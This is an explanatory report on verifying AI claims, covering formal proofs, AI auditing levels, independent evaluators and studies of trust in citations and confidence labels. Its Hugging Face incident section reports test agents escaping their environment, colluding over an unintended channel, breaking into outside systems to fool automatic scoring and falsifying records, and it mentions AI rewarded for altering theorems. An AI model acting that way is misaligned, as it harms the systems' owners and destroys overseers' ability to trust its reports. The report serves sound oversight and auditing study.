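Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties. If an AI proves a theorem, the proof is the evidence, so a mathematician can check it without access to the model or the company's records. *Proof assistants* such as Lean can help by checking that each step follows from the ones before, once the author has written the theorem and its proof in a formal language.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points out that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems with machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. He thinks this kind of verification is far less developed in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Taylor has a commercial interest in better verification because he runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, but readers can check his example for themselves.

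People can still make false claims about correct mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions, which was useful but much less impressive than solving the problems. Weil deleted the announcement.

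Lean could not have caught this mistake, because it can confirm that a solution is valid but not that it is new, and the claim was false because it called the problems "unsolved". Mathematicians corrected it quickly because the problems were on a public list and the solutions were in published papers. If the company had claimed only that GPT-5 was now "doing original mathematics", Bloom would have had nothing definite to refute.

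A year later, in October 2026, OpenAI released far more evidence when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) puts the number at 719, in 372 families. It reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions, and that OpenAI's repository warned of possible problems with some of the others. OpenAI's claim is more careful than Weil's because readers can see which results have been checked mechanically.

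By that count, more than half of the main results had no machine-checked proof. To check those, people would have to read the manuscripts closely, and Eigner and colleagues think there are too many for human referees to read in any reasonable time. It is safest to treat the results without Lean versions as proposals until experts examine them. Somebody also has to establish which results are new, as the Erdős episode showed.

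The manuscripts are good evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about the AI, because they don't by themselves show how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used, or how much people guided it. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't test it on another problem.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

A result that Lean has accepted may also differ from the one in the manuscript. Eigner and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the *claim* the author states, the *artefact* the computer checks, such as a formal theorem or a piece of code, and the *verdict* the checking software reports. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it cannot establish whether the artefact matches the claim. The table applies this distinction to mathematics, a medical trial and the imaginary drug chatbot.

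| | Claim | Artefact | Verdict | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A theorem in a manuscript | A formal statement and its proof | "Proof accepted" | The formal statement covers only prime numbers, while the theorem covers all odd ones |
| Medical trial | A drug lowers blood pressure in adults | A statistical script and its data | A significant result | The script leaves out people who stopped taking the drug |
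| Drug chatbot | It flags 95 per cent of dangerous combinations | One version, tested on one list | 95 per cent | The list contains only common drugs |

A mismatch can be very small. Eigner and colleagues describe how Bastounis and colleagues examined a published Lean version of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. One estimate in the Lean version used *m* + 5 derivatives instead of the correct *m* + 4. Lean accepted it because the altered statement also followed from its premises.

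Lean's conventions can also hide a problem. Lean assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, which most mathematicians would call undefined. By this convention, the lowest blood pressure in a group with no patients would be 0. Lean could accept a proof that uses this value even though the quantity it stands for doesn't exist.

Such mismatches are more likely when AI writes the formal version. If Lean rejects a statement, the AI revises it and tries again. Judging the AI only on whether Lean accepts its work rewards changing the theorem as much as repairing the proof. Asking other AIs to check the translation may not help much, because they can misread a sentence in the same way. In one 2026 project, AI translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean and other AIs did most of the checking for changes in meaning, but the result contained many incorrect statements.

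Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving ambiguity in ordinary language is, in general, harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever finish. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so no software can be relied on to compare a theorem with its Lean version correctly in every case. A mathematician can still make the comparison for a particular theorem.

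Eigner and colleagues therefore want people to make certain decisions. The author fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one. An auditor then translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes without an assumption that the claim depends on, the artefact never used that assumption. In a small trial, the team's software found that one claim could be read in two ways, and it proved one reading and refuted the other.

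The same precautions would suit a test of the drug chatbot. An examiner could write down what "dangerous" means before seeing any results, and replace verapamil in a question with a drug that is safe to take with Paxlovid. If the chatbot still warned of danger, it may have learned to warn about everything, in which case its 95 per cent would mean very little.

### Can verification undermine accountability?

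Computer scientists are developing ways to verify claims about AI without revealing a company's secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes research on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without showing the data. A company could use one to prove that the model answering users has the same weights as the model auditors examined. Another proposal is for secure hardware to issue a certificate for the complete system that auditors tested. The auditors would store the certificate in a public registry so that users could confirm that the company had not replaced the system since the audit.

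In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that such methods can undermine accountability. The designers of these methods have to simplify a question about a company's conduct so that a computer can answer it. According to Paris and colleagues, the designers share unexamined assumptions that lead to systematic fallacies. A dishonest company could exploit the resulting loopholes to obtain a technically valid proof of something less than it claims, and the public would then trust the process when it shouldn't.

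A company might prove that it uses the audited weights, and then add hidden instructions that tell the model to recommend a sponsor's painkiller. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't rule out the sponsor's influence on the advice patients receive. A certificate for the complete system could cover the instructions as well, but it still wouldn't show that the auditors had asked the kinds of questions patients ask.

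Suppose again that 200 companies say their systems are safe and 100 of them are right. All 100 honest companies obtain a mathematical proof, and 30 of the others obtain one through a loophole. A patient dealing with a company that has a proof should be about 77 per cent confident in its claim (100 ÷ 130), up from 50 per cent before she knew about the proof. If the words "mathematically proven" make her certain, she trusts the claim more than she should. All 130 proofs are valid, but 30 of them do not establish that the system is safe.

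Defenders of technical verification can reply that these are reasons to improve it and to describe its results more modestly. Without the proof, the patient would have only the company's word, which all 200 companies give. Unlike a vague promise, a technical check can often be repaired once researchers find a loophole in it. Brundage and colleagues never held that verification was enough, and they also wanted governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Paris and colleagues would keep verification, but they want more rigorous methods that combine technical and non-technical checks and draw on several disciplines.

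This reply works only if people keep asking about whatever the proof doesn't cover. A regulator might instead accept a certificate in place of an investigation, or a patient who would have rung her pharmacist might no longer do so. She could then be worse off than with no certificate, even though the certificate is real evidence. A certificate should therefore state which version and instructions it covers, and what nobody has tested. Taylor similarly wants public evaluations to report what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured.

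## Auditors and regulators who check on the public's behalf

An examiner would need to see things the company keeps from the public to write a certificate like that, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions and any contract with a sponsor. Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of how it trains its models, is commercially sensitive. Even the questions in a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous information.

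Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem. Most patients couldn't judge whether a test of a chatbot was any good, and Chaudhury's audit suggests that outsiders can directly verify only about a fifth of published claims. Shareholders have a similar problem with company accounts, and although they rarely see the invoices, they can read the opinion of an accountant who has seen them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for developers of frontier AI, defined as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice, and publish their conclusions. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 proposal that developers should make verifiable claims.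 Several of his new co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

### What auditors would examine

An auditor who tested only a company's public chatbot could assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. The company might also run an internal model with wider permissions and weaker controls, or relax a filter the week after the audit. It might leave its training computers exposed, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole.

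They therefore want auditors to examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be running a model the auditors have never seen. To learn about decisions, auditors would read incident reports, minutes and internal risk assessments, and interview staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

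Companies would need protection too. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use its laptops and sign confidentiality agreements. They would keep their tests secret from the company so that it couldn't train its model to pass them.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence than others, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives the estimates Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026. They call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

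| Level | Length and cost | What auditors would see | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret models; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
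| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

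At AAL-1, auditors take the company's word for much of what they can't see. They may catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The hospital team in Bursa could not do this with GPT-5. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties strongly distrust each other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

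Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

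An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies change their systems so often. The proposal would make each conclusion depend on stated conditions, such as the model version, and downgrade it when those conditions no longer hold. A patient using a chatbot could then see that an examiner had approved last month's version but not the current one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, a large number of agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

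Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives this sequence:

- **11–13 July:** The attack reaches its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack has affected its data.
- **19–20 July:** An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible.
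- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face publishes a technical account, with code and evidence from its systems.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, publish a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked them to make.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access behind that analysis. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written while reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

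The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI never intended, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce the test answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The press had reported that they broke in to steal the answers.

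The investigators also checked whether their records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each sender in their records. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Without the larger set, they would have based their report on a sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

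### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope of the investigation also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

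It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate and whether its planned repairs would work. The omission matters because OpenAI had an early warning. On 4 July, unusual activity by its agents caused an outage, and the company paused some tests while it investigated. It let those tests restart on 7 July, a day before the agents set up the channel they later used to plan the attack. The report gives these dates but does not judge the decision. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but must rely mostly on OpenAI to learn how well the company responded.

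Some doubts remained even within the agreed scope. The agents had experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. The investigators found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had the right to remove any confidential information from the report, and METR was allowed to say whether the removals mattered. METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know more than they would if OpenAI had cut the report without comment. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR partly fills this gap by explaining that the instructions allowed only one method of solving each task.

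### If the companies had kept quiet

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about such incidents only because the companies chose to report them. Their argument fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody had detected the break-ins at the time. If Anthropic had said nothing, the public might never have found out.

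Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were to blame. The public would have heard of the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing, but might never have connected it with OpenAI. Victims are a useful independent source as long as they notice the harm and can tell who caused it. A patient who faints after a chatbot's bad advice may not realize that the advice was harmful or that it caused the fainting.

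Voluntary reporting can also make honest companies look worse than secretive ones. Suppose ten companies each have a serious incident and only three report it. Anyone judging them by published incidents would avoid those three, although the other seven had just as many. Brundage and colleagues note that bad publicity can tempt developers to hide information and evaluators to soften their criticism. A legal duty to report would reduce this temptation, provided that someone could detect and punish failures to report.

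In August 2026, Freedman and Hadfield wrote in support of the FRONTIER Act, a proposal then before the US Congress. It would license independent organisations to judge whether developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, contained a similar idea. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

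The European Union has binding powers over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

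The Commission has these powers but does not necessarily examine every model. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring outside evaluations, at least when developers can find qualified evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but it makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

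In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. They rely on disclosure more than on outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues' comparison of laws and policies also shows that neither law covers harms such as addiction to AI or emotional dependence on it, so they probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that used flattery to keep a patient talking.

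Companies have promised more than these state laws require. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

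Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised in September to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the arrangement with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

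| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
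| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| What the evaluators can say about it | What kind of information is missing and whether they think the removal was justified | How the removals affect their conclusions |

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators don't have an employee's access. The terms seem to support him. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it or a record shows it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over an important kind of evidence. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused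 to confirm something.

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to what AAL-2 requires, but not all its evaluators get the same terms. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish. "Anthropic works with independent evaluators" could describe either arrangement, so the public learns little from that statement unless the company names the evaluator and the terms.

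### Who pays and who chooses

Financial auditing shows the risk of relying on auditors who have a financial stake in the company they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. A strict audit would have put that income at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud. The US Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

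Anthropic has not followed this lesson with all its evaluators. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. This doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient, but readers of a favourable report would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had done well or Accenture had gone easy on a business partner.

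Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards for AI. A lead auditor would own no shares in the company she audits, wait for some time before moving between auditing and industry, and disclose any financial ties. Her pay could not depend on the audit's result. She should also avoid relying too much on one client, which is difficult in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income often counts as a threat to independence. An auditor who worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent.

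An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR did at OpenAI, still depends on companies for access, so it is not fully independent. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and removals, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face the same dilemma.

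Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, staff who fear for their jobs are likely to tell evaluators less.

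One remedy is for somebody other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. Insurers could do it, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they would have little reason to look for harms that their policies don't cover. A regulator could also do it and pay auditors from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

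### Must the public now trust the auditor?

O'Neill admitted that the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and it applies to AI auditors too. If every check needs another check, auditing may never justify a patient's trust.

Science has the same problem. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes the widely held view, dating back to Hardwig, that scientists have to trust one another. Peer review and careful records reduce the risk of error or fraud, but scientists must then trust the reviewers and record-keepers. On this view, trust is acceptable when such checks control it and the trusted person can be held responsible. Science has produced a great deal of knowledge without an infinite series of checks, so the objection can't show that checking is useless.

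Koskinen is concerned about scientists' use of AI. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. With many AI systems, nobody fully understands how they reach their results, and the systems can't take responsibility themselves. Scientists who use them therefore depend on something they can neither fully check nor trust in the usual sense.

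The Hugging Face investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

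They could still take responsibility for how they used the model. They checked samples of its work by hand and warned readers about its weaknesses. This gives readers some reason to trust the main findings, such as the size of the attack, more than the model's summaries of individual agents' motives. Future audits will probably involve even more material, and it would help if auditors used a model from a company they weren't investigating.

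The chain of human checks doesn't have to be endless either, because each level can check a sample of the work below it. Suppose an oversight body repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random, and that a repeat always reveals a cover-up. An auditor who conceals one client's failings has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If she does it in 20 audits, the chance rises to about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), which would deter most auditors.

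Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body of this kind, modelled on the accounting board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments would appoint its members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a more modest check, a state register of AI auditors through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. An oversight body could still measure the wrong things and encourage the box-ticking that O'Neill criticised in British public services.

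Sampling also doesn't help if the auditor, the oversight body and the company all have an interest in good news. Independent sources such as victims, employees and journalists are valuable because they can report problems without going through any of the three. Hugging Face, for example, didn't need OpenAI's permission to report that someone had broken in.

Bran Knowles and John Richards suggest in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that most people don't judge individual AI systems. Much research on trust in AI concerns people who knowingly use a particular system, but the public also lives among many systems it didn't choose and may not notice. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust depends on whether institutions can set rules for AI and enforce them. They say companies should document their systems mainly so that outside auditors can hold them to those rules, even if the public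 never reads the documents.

Our patient already relies on medicines regulators in this way. She has probably never read a clinical trial of verapamil, but she knows that a regulator had to approve the drug and could withdraw it. As with her pharmacist, she can judge the regulator more easily than the drug. For instance, she may remember that it has taken other medicines off the market.

Knowles and Richards's theoretical model leaves open whether a particular institution deserves the public's trust. A regulator with large powers and few experts might approve almost anything. If it never rejected a system, the public couldn't tell whether every system was safe or nobody was looking closely. The same is true of evaluators who publish only favourable reports. A published rejection, with reasons that other experts could examine, would be better evidence that somebody was checking on the public's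 behalf.

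## What checking does to people's trust

Suppose our patient's chatbot starts putting a link under every answer, and an independent examiner certifies its knowledge of drug interactions. She now has better grounds for trusting it, but she may never hear of the certificate, and the link may reassure her even if she doesn't open it. Experiments and surveys can show how people respond to checks like these, but not whether the resulting trust is justified, since that depends on the chatbot itself.

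### Who opens the sources

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages and lists some of its sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its sources in about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

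The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for how people had worded their searches, but the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused people to look no further. Skipping the sources can also be sensible. Someone who asks Google when a shop closes loses little if the answer is wrong, so checking may not be worth her time. The 1 per cent figure covers all kinds of search, so it doesn't show how often people check answers about medicines.

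In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) describe a small experiment in which checking should have been more worthwhile. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without telling them to look at the references. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students moved the mouse over references only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent of the time. Yet average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and some may have already known the answers.

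People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggests. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Almost 95 per cent said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The two results are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. Looking for further information online was also among the most common ways of checking, and it wouldn't appear in a count of clicks on cited sources.

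### Trusting a link without opening it

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust. In March 2024, the researchers invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a special website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Some of those shown citations got links to pages relevant to the answer, and the rest got links the researchers had picked at random from other people's questions.

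One citation raised average trust from 7.73 to 8.10, or by about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). With five citations the average was 8.17, which was not significantly higher than with one. The researchers searched for the relevant links after ChatGPT had answered, so even those links were not the sources of its information.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They estimate that random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with none (0.39 − 0.27), and they don't report a direct test of whether that difference could be due to chance.

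The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also puzzling. Participants saw only a number such as "1" unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, which they did for fewer than 10 per cent of answers with citations. For the rest, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Most of the penalty must therefore have another cause, perhaps chance differences between the people in the two groups. Such differences could also explain part of the apparent benefit of having a citation. The analysis understates how likely they were, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

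*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence from a preregistered, randomised experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search. Reference links significantly increased their trust in AI search, even when the links were incorrect or the AI had invented them.

People who checked a citation in the ChatGPT experiment tended to trust the answer less. This fits the view, which Ding and colleagues draw from Annette Baier, that trusting people monitor less. But the correlation doesn't show whether doubt made people check or checking made them doubt. Participants who found a random link did not trust later answers any less, which suggests that the doubt often came first. If so, the people who trust the answers most, and so most need to discover a bad source, are among the least likely to check.

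### Explanations that people can test

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations rarely help a person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and that they do so only if they help the person verify the answer. Other explanations tend to make people trust the AI whether or not it is right.

Suppose a nurse answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone and an AI answers 80 correctly. If explanations persuade her to accept all of the AI's answers, her score rises to 80. Researchers who compared this only with her score alone would conclude that the explanations had improved her decisions. But she would have caught none of the AI's mistakes, and the same explanations would have lowered her score to 60 if the AI had scored 60. If the explanations instead helped her find and correct half of the better AI's 20 mistakes, she would score 90, more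 than either scored alone.

Our patient's chatbot might tell her that verapamil and Paxlovid are both widely used and that most patients tolerate them. This is plausible, but she can't tell from it whether the two are safe together. If the chatbot quoted the section of the Paxlovid leaflet on other medicines, she could spend a minute comparing the quotation with the leaflet in the box and, without knowing any pharmacology, see whether it mentioned verapamil.

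Some explanations are harder to use in this way. An account of which parts of the question most influenced a neural network might interest an engineer, but it wouldn't help the patient check the answer. Everett and colleagues report that studies have reached conflicting results on whether making AI easier to interpret increases trust, and this may be one reason why. An increase in trust is also a poor measure of success, because a bad explanation can increase trust too.

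Research that Warren and colleagues review supports part of Fok and Weld's argument. In one experiment, people who verified an AI's sources became better at judging when to rely on it, though they still sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. Another found that people engaged more with evidence when it was close at hand, for instance behind a button that opened it on the same page. Eight AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly tended to prefer excerpts from sources to bare links, and one said she would probably not open a link if she was in a hurry.

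### What people make of stated confidence

A chatbot could also tell people how confident it is. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested this on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Four of the paper's six authors worked at Meta, which makes chatbots. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and answer about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. For example, the right answer about labetalol gave a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg.

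Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons or a statement of high or low confidence. The confidence appeared as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), or an assured or cautious sentence alongside source icons. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the stated confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right.

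The confidence label influenced people's ratings even though it was uninformative. Among participants who saw a label, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label made as much difference as whether the answer was right. People were poor at spotting errors, and better labels could help them, but only slightly if labels have so little influence.

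The form of the indicator made little difference to trust. Participants trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than those with a percentage, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. None of the indicators significantly raised or lowered trust compared with showing no indicator.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Those who learned that it was right trusted the chatbot 1.9 standard deviations more than those who learned that it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Learning the result of this check affected trust roughly twelve times as much as the choice between indicators did.

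A percentage may also mean different things to different people. In the interviews, some people took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. She would check less than someone who took 85 per cent to mean a 15 per cent chance of error. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each reading is, but they show that a well-calibrated figure could still mislead people unless the chatbot explained it.

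The experiment measured trust and impressions but didn't require anyone to act on an answer. Other research that Warren and colleagues describe found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect how much people rely on an answer, as well as how much they trust it, and that small changes in wording matter. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept errors but more likely to reject correct answers. Suppose it stops a patient from accepting 10 wrong answers out of 100 but makes her reject 15 right ones. That would be worthwhile if a wrong answer could put her in hospital and a needless rejection only meant making a phone call, but it would probably be a nuisance if she were looking for recipe ideas.

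### Certificates and audits

Links, explanations and confidence labels accompany an AI's answers, while a certificate is a claim about the AI itself. In *signalling theory*, a seller who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality uses a signal, such as a label, to persuade the buyer. The signal can influence only buyers who understand it.

Research on whether labels increase trust has had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, reviews several studies. One from 2008 found that labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants did not understand them or had not seen them before. A 2024 study also found no effect from AI certification labels. But research on online shops, including a 2016 study by Kim and colleagues, found that seals of assurance increased customers' trust and eased their concerns about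 the platforms.

These results may be compatible. People have seen shops' seals for years and know what could go wrong when they pay a stranger online, but they may not know what an AI certificate covers. The review also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", above which a label no longer increases trust. If so, a label would help only systems that people would otherwise doubt.

If that is right, a careless certifier could do more harm than a useless one, because its certificates would most affect trust in the systems people had reason to doubt, including some they were right to avoid. Evidence that certificates raise trust would therefore not be enough to recommend them. Researchers would also need to know whether certificates led people to trust good systems more than bad ones.

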